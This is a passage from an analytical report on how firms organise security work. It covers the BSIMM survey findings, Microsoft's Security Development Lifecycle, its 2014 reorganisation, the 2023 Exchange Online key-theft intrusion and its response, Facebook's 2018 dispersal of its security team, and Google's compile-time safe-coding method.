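| Specialists and champions combined | 0.69 | 48% |
| Specialists alone | 0.56 | 31% |
| Developers | 0.49 | 24% |

The correlation was not predicted. Part of it must come from firm size, since large firms have more staff of every kind. Part also comes from the scoring, which rewards recruiting and training champions. Like the BSIMM14 figures, the correlation suggests that champions add to central work rather than replace it.

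Based on these results, the paper recommends that a new programme begin with the 11 central activities that most firms perform and recruit as many champions as it can. The central group should leave the technical side of security to product teams, with help from champions, and concentrate on matters that affect the whole company, such as standards, the induction of new staff, management processes and the use of open-source software. The paper speculates that penetration testing and threat modelling will then be skills for champions, while central specialists will need to negotiate, teach and understand software architecture.

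The large gains in standards, supplier terms and staff induction fit the third piece of advice, but the rest of the data fits it badly. In 2019–20 the central group still reviewed code in 53% of firms and took part in architecture work in 57%, only slightly less than four years earlier. The 11 starting activities also include technical work, namely code review by the central group and the building of security features. The stated reason for trusting the survey as a guide is that firms can copy the leading ones. Those firms added cross-company work and kept most of their technical work, so copying them would mean doing both.

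The small size of most central groups is a better argument for the advice. But people who write standards for code need to understand code. McGraw and colleagues observed in 2018 that all good central groups seemed to include people with deep coding experience. They advised firms that could not find security specialists to hire developers and train them. One of the colleagues, Migues, also worked on both of the later studies.

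## Microsoft from the 2014 break-up of Trustworthy Computing to 2026

Microsoft's record shows who held which security duties more clearly than the BSIMM surveys do. The company published the rules of its security programme, and in September 2014 it broke up the department that ran the programme.

The programme dates from 15 January 2002, when Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, emailed all employees about what he called trustworthy computing. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had recently spread through computers running Microsoft software, and government agencies and financial companies had been complaining, according to the security news site Threatpost. Gates told employees that if they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should choose the fix. Trustworthy Computing became the name of the initiative and later of a department. Much of the argument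 in 2014 was about whether breaking up the department meant giving up the initiative.

### The Final Security Review

In early 2002 Microsoft gave whole product teams security training and had them search their code for flaws. These "security pushes" compressed work that belonged at several stages of development into a short period. By 2004 Microsoft had turned them into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two members of Microsoft's security staff, describes how it worked.

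During design, each product team did threat modelling, which means working out what attackers might want and how they could reach it. While writing code, the team ran static analysis tools and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. During beta testing, the team reviewed the code again, including old code that nobody had changed. Microsoft was making all this mandatory for software that handled personal data, was meant for organisations, or connected to a network, but standalone games for very young children were exempt.

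A central team called the Secure Windows Initiative carried out the Final Security Review, the last step before release, two to six months before the software was finished. The product team filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. Reviewers rechecked bugs that the product team had first marked as security problems and later judged harmless, and checked whether the software could withstand attacks recently found in similar products. Major versions also got a penetration test, but Lipner and Howard did not regard testing as a way to make software secure. If the testers found many flaws, earlier stages had failed, and the product team was supposed to redo them.

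The same central team wrote the lifecycle, trained engineers, investigated flaws that outsiders reported, and assigned each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy" inside Microsoft. Microsoft deliberately kept the team small, and advisers helped product teams fix their own problems rather than fixing them for the teams. So by 2005, nine years before the break-up, product teams already did most of the hands-on work, while the central team kept the standards, the training and the final check.

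Microsoft's *Phase 5*, public guidance on the release stage with a 2012 copyright date, shows more clearly how far that check amounted to a veto. A team that could not meet a requirement asked its security adviser for an exception, preferably long before the review. The adviser granted it if the overall risk was tolerable, and the team had to log the unresolved problem and correct it in the next release. If the adviser refused and no compromise was possible, the product could not ship, and the team could either fix what it could or appeal to higher management. The adviser and the team wrote a joint report for the appeal, which typically went to the executives in charge of the business unit and of company-wide security and privacy.

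The adviser could therefore stop a release, but executives could overrule the adviser, and the guidance leaves open which executive prevailed if the executives disagreed. The violations it lists for reporting to executives include claiming an "FSR pass" contrary to the evidence and releasing software without the proper signature. This suggests that the sign-off was a procedural requirement, with no technical control to block an unsigned release. Microsoft also says that the guidance is not the exact process it follows for every product. Still, the guidance describes a central veto with a defined appeal, which is stronger than the unenforced checkpoints in many BSIMM firms.

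Lipner and Howard report that the first Final Security Review significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003, and that the product's web server needed only one security bulletin in its first two years. They wrote that it was too early to conclude that the lifecycle made Microsoft's software safer, which seems right given how few products they had to compare.

### The September 2014 break-up

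The large, separate department that Microsoft broke up was younger than the initiative and had lasted only about six years. Christopher Budd, who worked in Microsoft's security response centre for ten years, recalled that the security engineering groups had been part of the Windows product group until about 2008. Microsoft then merged them into Trustworthy Computing, which had been much smaller.

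On 18 September 2014 Microsoft announced 2,100 of a planned 18,000 job cuts. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, some of these were in Trustworthy Computing, though Microsoft would not say how many people worked in the group or how many of them it was cutting. The remaining engineers went to the Cloud and Enterprise division, and the policy staff went to Legal and Corporate Affairs. John Lambert, a general manager in the group, wrote on Twitter that the lifecycle, operational security, penetration testing, the response centre and BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference, were "just under a new roof".

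Scott Charney, who led Trustworthy Computing, gave more detail four days later in Microsoft's *Looking Forward*. He wrote that he would keep leading the team in the cloud division. The team would remain responsible across the company for the Security Development Lifecycle and for Operational Security Assurance, a companion programme for running online services securely. Privacy work would go to engineering and legal groups.

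Between them, Charney and Lambert said where four of the five functions went: incident response, penetration testing, policy (the lifecycle's rules), and the lifecycle's shared tools. Neither mentioned the fifth, release authority. The Final Security Review was part of the lifecycle, so it presumably moved too, but Charney did not say who would now hear an appeal against an adviser's refusal.

*How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported that some security experts feared Microsoft was giving security less weight. Threatpost said talented staff might leave. Around the same time, IT professionals were complaining that a growing number of the monthly patches, which Trustworthy Computing oversaw, were faulty.

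Charney replied that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not reflect a loss of commitment. He argued that Microsoft had built its security processes for boxed products on a three-year cycle, and that these processes no longer suited constantly changing software or government-backed attackers. Central tools and oversight, he said, were still necessary but no longer sufficient. His reasons are plausible, and many firms were moving towards faster releases in 2014. But he also listed "more lean and efficient" support among the aims, and the changes coincided with layoffs, so saving money was probably part of the motive.

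Budd offered a better defence of the move. He wrote that a group's power at Microsoft came from the revenue it was responsible for, and Trustworthy Computing earned none. He thought that the security groups had accomplished more when they were part of Windows, and he pointed out that Microsoft last made major changes to its patching process during that period. By his account, a separate department appeared to have authority that only a product division really had. Budd relied on his own experience, and he conceded that the result depended entirely on how well Microsoft carried out the change.

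The group also lost some independence in the move. After 2014 Charney's team still served every product, but it sat inside a division with its own products to ship. If a cloud team wanted an exception, the same senior executive could be responsible for both that team and Charney's. The same had been true when the security groups sat inside Windows. Budd says that arrangement worked well, but this report has no other account of it.

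### From a reported flaw to a monthly patch

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles flaws in all the company's products, kept its role throughout. Outside researchers send it reports through a website. According to Microsoft's guide for researchers, the centre and the product team then divide the work.

| Stage | Response centre | Product team | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Checks that the report describes a security flaw and picks the product team | Receives the report | Up to two business days |
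| Reproduction | Makes the flaw happen again and rates its severity | | A few days to two weeks |
| Repair | Keeps in touch with the engineers and the researcher | Writes the fix | Longest stage |
| Release | Confirms the researcher's credit and announces the fix | Finishes the fix and sets a target date | Often until the next monthly release |

A case manager at the centre follows each accepted report from beginning to end. The centre sends flaws it rates critical or important to the product team for repair. It closes cases it rates moderate or low, although Microsoft may consider them when developing later versions. The portal marks these closed cases "Complete", but according to the guide this does not mean the flaw has been fixed. The centre therefore decides which flaws product teams must fix now, and the engineers who own the code fix them.

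It rates flaws on the "bug bar", the Security Development Lifecycle's severity scale. *Phase 5* makes the same scale the default for judging whether a product is fit to ship. The same standard therefore applies to flaws that product teams must fix before release and to flaws that researchers find afterwards, whichever product they are in.

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture crashes a word processor and lets an attacker take control of the computer. The word processor's team could fix its own copy of the picture-decoding code in a day. But the flaw may come from a component that Windows and a mail program also use, and publishing the fix for one product would then show attackers where to look in the other two. The team also has no reason to know about similar mistakes elsewhere, and it can't order another team to delay or speed up its release.

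Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Security Update* (2022) lists the steps the company takes before releasing a fix. Investigators look for variants of the flaw in the surrounding code and check for effects across the company's products and services. Selected outside partners test the update in real conditions, and shortly before release Microsoft gives security companies guidance on detecting attacks. Staff also write the public description of the flaw, including any workarounds for customers who can't install the update at once. Microsoft cites the time these steps take when customers ask why it doesn't release fixes immediately.

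Microsoft normally releases finished updates together at 10 a.m. Pacific time on the second Tuesday of each month. Until 2003 it released them whenever they were ready. According to Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018), the monthly releases began in October 2003, and a predictable date lets corporate administrators plan testing and installation. Dozens of product teams could keep to one date without a central group, but somebody would have to decide which fixes could wait and which needed an emergency release.

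Product teams still have to prepare for emergencies. Under *Phase 5*, a team without an established maintenance group had to name three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers as emergency contacts, with somebody available at all hours. It also had to list code it had taken from elsewhere, because it might have to issue an update to fix a flaw in another team's code.

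This process suits software that customers install. Microsoft can repair online services on its own servers, leaving customers nothing to install, so most cases in those services fall outside the monthly cycle. In 2023 the most damaging failure came from an online service.

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board, which also interviewed the company's competitors.

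Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. When a user logs in, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The email server accepts any token with a valid signature, without requiring the password again. Anyone with the key can sign tokens in any user's name.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, was using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It read the mail of 22 organisations and of more than 500 related personal accounts, including that of the US Commerce Secretary. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Three weaknesses made this possible:

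- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, however, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a large outage. No system warned anyone that old keys were still active.
- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had created a single published list of valid keys for consumer and business accounts, at customers' request, but had not properly updated the code libraries that were supposed to tell the two kinds apart.
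- Microsoft had no check that would spot a token that its own systems had not issued.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June, because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. It told Microsoft the next day.

The response function, which had stayed central, then coordinated the investigation well, much as its designers intended, but it misinformed customers for six months about the likely source of the key. By 27 June Microsoft had given the incident its highest severity rating, which brought in senior leadership and the board of directors. Specialist teams worked on containment, customer notification and how the attackers got the key, for which they drew up 46 hypotheses. Nine months later Microsoft still did not know the answer, because it had no logs that would show the theft. In September 2023 the response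 centre's blog had said that the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

### The Review Board's findings

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It based this on the technical errors, the failure to detect the theft, the uncorrected blog post and a comparison with other cloud providers. Google, for instance, had moved as far as possible to tokens that it records in a database when issuing them, so it can recognise a forgery. Amazon gave each customer's users separate keys and limited each signature to one action. The comparison is the Board's strongest evidence because it shows that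 the missing controls were practical.

Two other items concerned different attacks. In 2021 Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before, and Microsoft did not notice that the laptop was compromised. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group linked to Russian intelligence had read senior employees' email. The Board's review did not cover the second attack, so the Board relied on Microsoft's disclosures about it.

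The Board tied its criticism of Microsoft's culture to particular decisions. When key replacement caused an outage, Microsoft stopped replacing keys and did not make an automatic replacement system a priority. The harm from the outage was immediate and visible, while an old key that remained valid did no harm until somebody stole it. The Board quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that Microsoft had moved away from its principles. It recommended that the chief executive and directors take direct charge of a public reform plan with dates, and that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

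### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported, and introduced the new governance structure in May 2024, after the report came out. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* describes the initiative as a reaction to the report, but only the later parts could have been.

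A Cybersecurity Governance Council now sets priorities for the whole company under the chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy. Its members include deputy security chiefs for engineering divisions such as Azure, AI and gaming, and for company-wide matters such as acquisitions. John Lambert, who had said in 2014 that the security functions were only being relocated, became the deputy for the threat landscape. Senior leaders review progress every week, and the board of directors reviews it every quarter. Microsoft also ties pay to security performance, and it reported that by April 2025 every employee had a security priority in their performance review.

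Each deputy covers one domain in detail, while the council compares risks across all domains. By April 2025 all 14 deputies had listed and ranked the risks in their domains. Microsoft said it wanted security to be "embedded throughout the organization" as well as centralised, and the structure resembles the matrix that BSIMM identified in other firms. Microsoft does not say in its summaries whether a deputy can stop a division's launch if the head of that division objects. *Phase 5* had provided a formal appeal for such disputes.

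Several early changes directly addressed the Board's criticisms. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware and was replacing them automatically. By the following April, a single hardened code library was checking 90% of the identity tokens for Microsoft's own applications. In 2023 a fault in common libraries had exposed customers across many organisations. Microsoft's remedy was a better shared library, but any mistakes in it would spread just as widely. Engineering teams were also adopting a logging standard that required logs to be kept for at least two years, which might have helped investigators trace the stolen key.

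Microsoft also still uses the older lifecycle. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes security reviews that new features in online services must pass before release. Central tools track which services and AI models need a review and guide developers through the requirements. Microsoft says its own staff and outside firms run penetration tests on these services. The lifecycle began when products came out every two or three years, and the Final Security Review suited that schedule. Reviews now have to keep up with services that change all the time, which may be why tools do the tracking instead of an assigned adviser.

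Progress on the initiative's objectives has been steady but slow. In April 2025 Microsoft counted 28 objectives, of which five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. It also describes three new deputy posts on the council, covering suppliers, business functions and European cybersecurity law. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten objectives had not made significant progress more than two and a half years after the launch.

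Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the summary that accompanied the July report, credits the deputies and a central risk register with holding people accountable. Phishing-resistant login covered 99.97% of user-device pairs. Default settings kept 83% of build pipelines from fetching software packages from unapproved sources. An AI system examined the code, network layout and settings of cloud services together, and security engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings. All these figures come from Microsoft, and most measure how widely it has installed a control, which is easier to count than attacks prevented. The 90% figure does not account for flaws the system missed.

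The council restored, at least on paper, the direct attention from senior executives that Gates's memo had brought in 2002. The lifecycle and the response centre did not need restoring, because Microsoft had kept both after 2014. Some of the 2024 structure is probably new, since the public record does not show that Trustworthy Computing ever kept a register of risks across the company's own networks and services, or had a member in every division. Microsoft built the 2024 structure under pressure from a government report.

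### Did the 2014 change cause the later failures?

The break-up could plausibly be to blame for the halt in key replacement, because a strong central group's job is to challenge such decisions. The people running the service had just had an outage, and the risk of halting replacement fell on customers of other parts of the company. An independent reviewer could have demanded a deadline for automating it, as advisers did when they granted exceptions under the lifecycle. Layoffs and departures in 2014 may also have removed people who would have objected, although Microsoft never said how many it lost.

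However, the timing fits poorly with the break-up as the cause. Microsoft designed the consumer identity system more than 20 years before the Board's review and replaced its keys by hand from the start, so the weakness existed throughout the years of the separate department. The Board traced the industry's attention to key theft to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that hit Google and many other companies, and found that the other major providers responded by strengthening their identity systems. Trustworthy Computing was at full strength for five years after Aurora. Unless the other providers made all their changes after 2014, Microsoft began to fall behind while the department still existed. Microsoft stopped replacing keys seven years after the break-up, by which time it had a much larger cloud business and had bought many companies.

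The failures also occurred in places that a Final Security Review would not have examined. Deciding to stop replacing keys is not a product release, so it doesn't require an adviser's signature. The closest programme was Operational Security Assurance, which Charney said would stay company-wide. Either it didn't cover the age of signing keys, or it did and nobody enforced it. Either way, the gap was in something Microsoft had kept central. The lifecycle was more relevant to the faulty libraries, since threat modelling should cover what happens when two systems share a list of keys. But Microsoft had kept the lifecycle company-wide too, and it didn't prevent the error.

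The Board does not mention the 2014 reorganisation in its findings on culture, and it does not say when Microsoft drifted from Gates's memo. It compared Microsoft's technical controls with those of other providers, but not how the companies organised their security staff. The comparison is therefore evidence that Microsoft did worse, but not that dispersing the department was the reason. If Trustworthy Computing lacked influence because it earned no revenue, as Budd argues, keeping it intact might have changed little.

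The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that keeping the rules and the response centre company-wide was not enough to make a service team fix a known weakness when the fix was difficult. Microsoft's remedy was to add people responsible for particular divisions and to hold executives accountable for the results. To test whether the break-up mattered, outsiders would need to know who approved the 2021 decision to stop replacing keys, whether anyone in the security organisation reviewed it, and whether the equivalent reviewers in 2013 would have had the right to see such a decision.

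## Facebook after it dispersed its security team in 2018

In 2018, Facebook moved its security staff into other divisions and did not replace its departing chief security officer. Nobody at the company held a similar title for almost four years. Microsoft, by contrast, kept the leader of its Trustworthy Computing group and a team that served the whole company when it broke up the group in 2014. Facebook is therefore the closest thing to a test of operating without a central security group, although much of its company-wide security work continued under other managers.

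### How the team came apart

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, started the reorganisation. In a March 2018 memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News published that July, he wrote that he had opened talks about the structure of the information security team just before Thanksgiving 2017. He thought organisational problems had hampered the company's work on election security in 2016. The outcome was not the one he had proposed, but he announced it to staff in January 2018 and committed to staying until August.

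In March, the New York Times reported that other managers had taken over Stamos's daily duties the previous December and that his team had shrunk from 120 people to three, according to Dark Reading's summary, *Facebook CISO Stamos to Depart from the Social Media Firm* (2018). The team had moved to the product and infrastructure divisions. In his memo, Stamos objected to several of the Times's claims, above all that he had quit in anger, but he did not dispute the headcount.

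A security engineer who joins the team that builds Messenger is embedded, but one who joins an infrastructure division, which runs servers and tools for every product, may still count as central. Neither Dark Reading nor the company said how many people went to product teams and how many to infrastructure, so the fall from 120 to three is a better measure of how much Stamos's team shrank than of how many central security staff Facebook lost.

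On 1 August 2018, Facebook explained why it would not replace Stamos. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018) said the company had already embedded its "security engineers, analysts, investigators, and other specialists" in product and engineering teams to deal better with emerging threats, and would keep evaluating which structure worked best. This explains why the specialists moved but not why they no longer needed a chief, since a company can have both. Stamos's memo suggests a simpler reason. The reorganisation had left a large gap between the responsibilities he felt the title carried and what he could achieve, and a successor would have faced the same problem. His reported disagreements with other executives over Russian election meddling may also have made Facebook less inclined to keep the post.

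Facebook dropped the position of chief security officer but still had an executive responsible for security engineering. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Ditching Chief Security Officer Position*, citing the Times, reported that the security team would no longer exist as a separate entity. Business Insider's *Meet 16 of Facebook's most important engineers*, written after Stamos, the chief security officer, had left, names Pedro Canahuati as the leader of the company's engineering security efforts. *Pedro Canahuati*, a page published by his later employer 1Password, gives his last Facebook title as vice-president of engineering for security and privacy.

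### Shared tools and the bug bounty

The fullest description of the new arrangement came a year after the reorganisation from Greene (2019), in *Designing Security for Billions*. Collin Greene signed it as "Manager of Product Security", a title that is itself some evidence of a surviving specialist team. He wrote that security engineers were embedded throughout the company, and then described five layers of protection, most of which no single product team could have provided for itself:

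- Secure frameworks, such as the programming language Hack and an extension called XHP, which helps prevent one common type of web flaw.
- Automated tools that search code for mistakes.
- Peer review of every code change, and review by security experts of the designs of certain new features.
- Unannounced attacks by an internal red team, a group of employees who play the part of real attackers.
- The bug bounty.

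New engineers also learned the basic security processes in a six-week course. Greene was writing for the public after several scandals, so his account is probably flattering, but a Facebook security engineer gave developers much the same list three months later. The engineer's slides for a London meeting, *Move fast and secure things* (the_st0rm, 2019), list frameworks, security reviews, automation and the bounty as the ways of securing the code. They also report more than 100,000 changes a week. If the old team of 120 had tried to read every change, each member would have had over 800 a week.

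Facebook handled that volume with a static analysis tool called Zoncolan. *Zoncolan* (2019) was the company's first detailed account of it. The tool checked the web code, more than 100 million lines of Hack, for classes of security and privacy problem suited to static analysis. Greene had described how such a tool improves. When anyone finds a bug, by any method, specialists look for its root cause, and they may then write a new detection rule, change a framework or create new training. A bug in one product can therefore lead to a check on the code of the others, which would be much harder if each product team ran its own scanner.

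Facebook added tools for other parts of its code. Pysa covers Python, and Mariana Trench, which Facebook (2021) released as open source, covers mobile apps including Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook (2021) described nearly a decade of investment in its analysis tools when it announced an award for them, so the work began well before the dispersal and continued through it. Automated tools found more than half of the security bugs the company detected in the first half of 2021. That share counts only detected bugs, so it does not show how many the tools missed. Still, shared tooling is the clearest example of a function that Facebook kept central. The company built these tools to help security engineers cover more code, so the tools also made it easier to spread those engineers across teams.

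The bug bounty, which dates from 2011, also continued. According to Facebook's *Marking the 10th Anniversary of Our Bug Bounty Program* (2020), the company had widened the programme over the years to cover app developers who misuse Facebook data and flaws in other companies' apps. In October 2020, while it had no security chief, it added a loyalty scheme with bonuses and early access to new features. Greene put total payments at over $7.5 million in January 2019. By late 2025 the company, now called Meta, had paid over $25 million to more than 1,400 researchers (Meta, 2025). Payments therefore averaged roughly $1 million a year before 2019 and $2.5 million a year since. The figures are the company's own and are not quite consistent, since Greene counted researchers in more than 100 countries and the later total covers 88. The payments show that somebody receives and judges reports for the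 whole company, but not how quickly product teams fix the flaws.

### The red team and Red Team X

The red team was active the year after the dispersal. *Facebook's ‘Red Team X’ Hunts Bugs Beyond the Social Network's Walls*, by Hasnain, quotes WIRED magazine on two exercises from 2019. In one, team members carried network equipment around a corporate campus in a backpack and tricked people into joining a fake guest Wi-Fi network. In the other, they installed more than 30,000 cryptominers (programs that use a computer's processing power to earn digital currency) on live Facebook servers, hoping the commotion would hide more serious hacking. An attack on that scale needs permission from someone with authority over the servers of many products, so a team embedded in one product probably could not have run it.

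In spring 2020, Facebook added a second team, Red Team X, led by Vlad Ionescu, to look for flaws in products that Facebook uses but did not make. According to ETCentric's *Facebook’s Red Team X Finds Bugs in Third Party Products* (2021), requests to examine such products had been growing during the pandemic, and Facebook's engineers now asked the team to examine products they were using. The team was still operating in June 2023, when the Meta Tech Podcast (2023) interviewed Ionescu about how it ranked these requests, among other things.

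Some of Red Team X's findings affected far more people than Facebook's staff. The team read through the kernel, the core of Apple's operating system, and found a flaw that let an attacker run code there. Apple's fixes covered iPhones, watches and televisions as well as Macs. Meta's *Bug bulletin* (2022) also lists a series of flaws in EternalTerminal, a free program that keeps a remote session alive through network outages. A product manager has little reason to pay for an audit of Apple's kernel, because a flaw there threatens every product a little and no single product team is responsible for it. Google's Project Zero does comparable research, but Red Team X starts from what its own company's engineers rely on, so its work falls somewhere between penetration testing and open-ended offensive research.

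Facebook created Red Team X two years after the dispersal, so this report counts it as new rather than kept. It is still unusual evidence, because Facebook had recently announced that it was embedding its specialists and then set up another specialist team to serve the whole company.

### Investigation and response

Incident response survived with more disruption. The teams that traced foreign influence campaigns kept working, and Facebook exposed a new political disinformation campaign on 31 July 2018, the day before it confirmed Stamos's departure. But having a team did not guarantee that anyone acted on its findings. In *Facebook Is Failing in Global Disinformation Fight, Says Former Worker*, Frenkel (2020) reported that a former employee on the team against fake activity said executives had ignored her repeated warnings or been slow to react.

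For ordinary security failures, the company could still gather people from different teams. In March 2019, Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Facebook had stored users' passwords in readable form. Renfro, a Facebook engineer, said that after the first discoveries the team set up a small task force, which searched broadly for other cases and reviewed logs for signs of abuse. Greene said that after a red team attack, staff from security, privacy, legal, communications and other departments rehearsed how they would respond to a real one.

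In April 2020 Facebook reorganised its detection-engineering and alert-response teams in London, Seattle and Menlo Park, displacing more than two dozen people. Detection engineers build the systems that notice intrusions, and alert responders investigate the warnings. The company said it was investing in automated detection. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* reported that Facebook had since advertised for engineers to build such systems, and that infighting in the department may have contributed to the reorganisation.

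In its account of these cuts, the Times said Facebook had "dissolved and dispersed its security group over the last two years". Guy Rosen, then the vice-president for integrity, replied that the security team had grown substantially over the same period, according to Business Standard's *Facebook cuts back on cybersecurity team as it invests more in automation*. Both could be right, because a company that embeds its specialists in other teams can employ more of them after closing the central group. But Rosen gave no figure, and Facebook used the word "security" loosely in those years. The 10,000 security staff that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to hire in 2017 included content moderators. The cuts do show that Facebook still had dedicated response teams of some size two years after its central team had supposedly fallen to three people.

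### A security chief again

Meta appointed Rosen as its chief information security officer in June 2022. Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022) called him the first person to hold the role. That is true of the exact title, but Stamos had done a similar job as chief security officer. In a memo quoted by PYMNTS, Zuckerberg made Rosen accountable for abuse on the platforms as well as for the security of Meta's products, infrastructure and information. Rosen said he would "continue to oversee" these risks, which suggests that the title partly recognised work he was already doing.

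Meta's annual report of February 2024, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Meta Platforms, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), describes the post in similar terms. The chief leads the cybersecurity programme and "oversees teams across the company", and management maintains the security policies and reports to two board committees. This wording could equally describe a large central department or a few staff coordinating engineers who answer to other executives.

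Rosen, the first person to hold the post, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving. By 22 July Meta had hired Assaf Keren, a former security chief at PayPal, to replace him, according to SecurityWeek and The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026). The company filled the post within weeks, after what The Next Web called a year of security incidents, although in 2018 it had argued that it did not need to replace its departing security chief.

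Rosen's appointment in 2022 again made one executive responsible for all of Meta's security, but it does not seem to have restored a lost team or function. The tools, the bug bounty and the red team had stayed central, and Meta had set up Red Team X while it had no security chief. Policy probably stayed central as well, since peer review was compulsory for all code in 2019, although Greene did not say who set that rule. Having one executive responsible could matter a good deal when two divisions disagree about a risk.

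Public evidence doesn't show whether Facebook's security staff could block a launch after the dispersal. Greene wrote that security experts gave "feedback" on certain designs, but he did not mention a power to refuse a launch. Stamos's memo had urged the company to reward "not shipping when that is the wiser decision" in performance reviews, which implies that the reviews didn't do so in 2018. Security staff may never have had a veto, in which case the dispersal didn't remove one. Some central reviewers also lost their jobs after the new post was created. In autumn 2025, while Rosen held it, Meta cut jobs in its product-risk, shared-services and Global Security & Privacy groups because it had automated some of their work, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Meta attributed the cuts to the maturity of its programme and would not say how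 many jobs it cut.

### The Baig lawsuit

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company in a California federal court in September 2025. According to Schneier on Security's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (2025), he alleges that Meta deliberately left security flaws unrepaired, in breach of a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. He claims that attackers took over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 takeovers were locking as many as 400,000 users a day out of their accounts. He also says he warned his superiors about missing protections against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reports his claim that 1,500 engineers could access users' personal data without leaving a trace.

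Meta fired Baig in February 2025, citing poor performance, which Baig calls a pretext. By his account, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he had told Zuckerberg less than two months earlier that he had tipped off the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Meta asked the judge to dismiss his lawsuit.

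Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation lawsuit against Meta on 23 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged the elements of securities or wire fraud, or that he had reported violations of the securities regulator's rules on cybersecurity disclosure. His complaints therefore fell outside the law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* gives the further reason that his cybersecurity reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Baig could file a corrected complaint.

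The ruling depended on what kind of complaint the law protects, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Baig says about WhatsApp. Even if his takeover figures were accurate, they would be an uncertain measure of software security, because criminals can steal an account by tricking its owner into handing over a login code. His claim about the engineers' access bears more directly on how Meta organised its security. If it is true, WhatsApp had its own security head, who found a serious weakness and could not get it fixed. Much of the period he complains about was also after June 2022, by which time Meta had a company-wide chief information security officer.

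## Shared security tools at Google and Netflix

A security chief who has to persuade other managers to fix each weakness, as Baig says he had to at WhatsApp, depends on their priorities. A central group that controls the development tools can avoid some of those arguments. Facebook's scanners search for mistakes in code that developers have already written. Google also changed its tools so that code with certain kinds of flaws doesn't build. Netflix gave its developers safer components and mostly let them choose whether to use them.

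### Safe coding

Christoph Kern, a Google security engineer, points out in *Secure by Design at Google* (2024) that companies keep releasing products with security defects despite the many books on secure software design. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), he argues for moving responsibility for common flaws to the languages, libraries, and build and deployment tools that developers use. *Safe Coding* (2025), also from Google, explains why developers' care is not enough. A database command or a piece of web markup is safe only if no attacker wrote part of it. Developers have to ensure this themselves, but in a complex system it is hard to know where a piece of text came from.

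The fullest description of Google's method comes from Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, published in 2021. It deals with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside somebody else's web page, where it can read the visitor's private data. The method has four steps:

1. Security engineers list the browser functions that can turn text into running code. They compiled the list by reading the web standards, and added risky functions from libraries in common use at Google.
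2. The compiler, the program that checks and translates code before release, rejects any code that uses a function on the list. Google does not accept code into its shared repository if it fails to compile.
3. The security engineers supply replacement functions that accept only special types. A type is a label, such as "number" or "text", that the compiler tracks for each value. The type `SafeHtml` marks web markup that is safe to display, and five other types cover web addresses, scripts and styles.
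4. Developers can create a `SafeHtml` value from text written into the program itself, which an attacker cannot alter, or from a template that cleans any text inserted into it. They can also pass text through a sanitiser, which strips out anything that could run. A fourth route accepts any text at all, but a security expert must review each use of it.

Suppose the online shop has a page that repeats whatever the customer searched for. These lines use the function names that Wang and colleagues give:

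```
const term = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get('kw');

document.write('Results for ' + term);               // error: banned function
safeDocumentWrite(document, 'Results for ' + term);  // error: plain text, not SafeHtml
safeDocumentWrite(document,
    SafeHtml.sanitize('Results for ' + term));       // compiles
```

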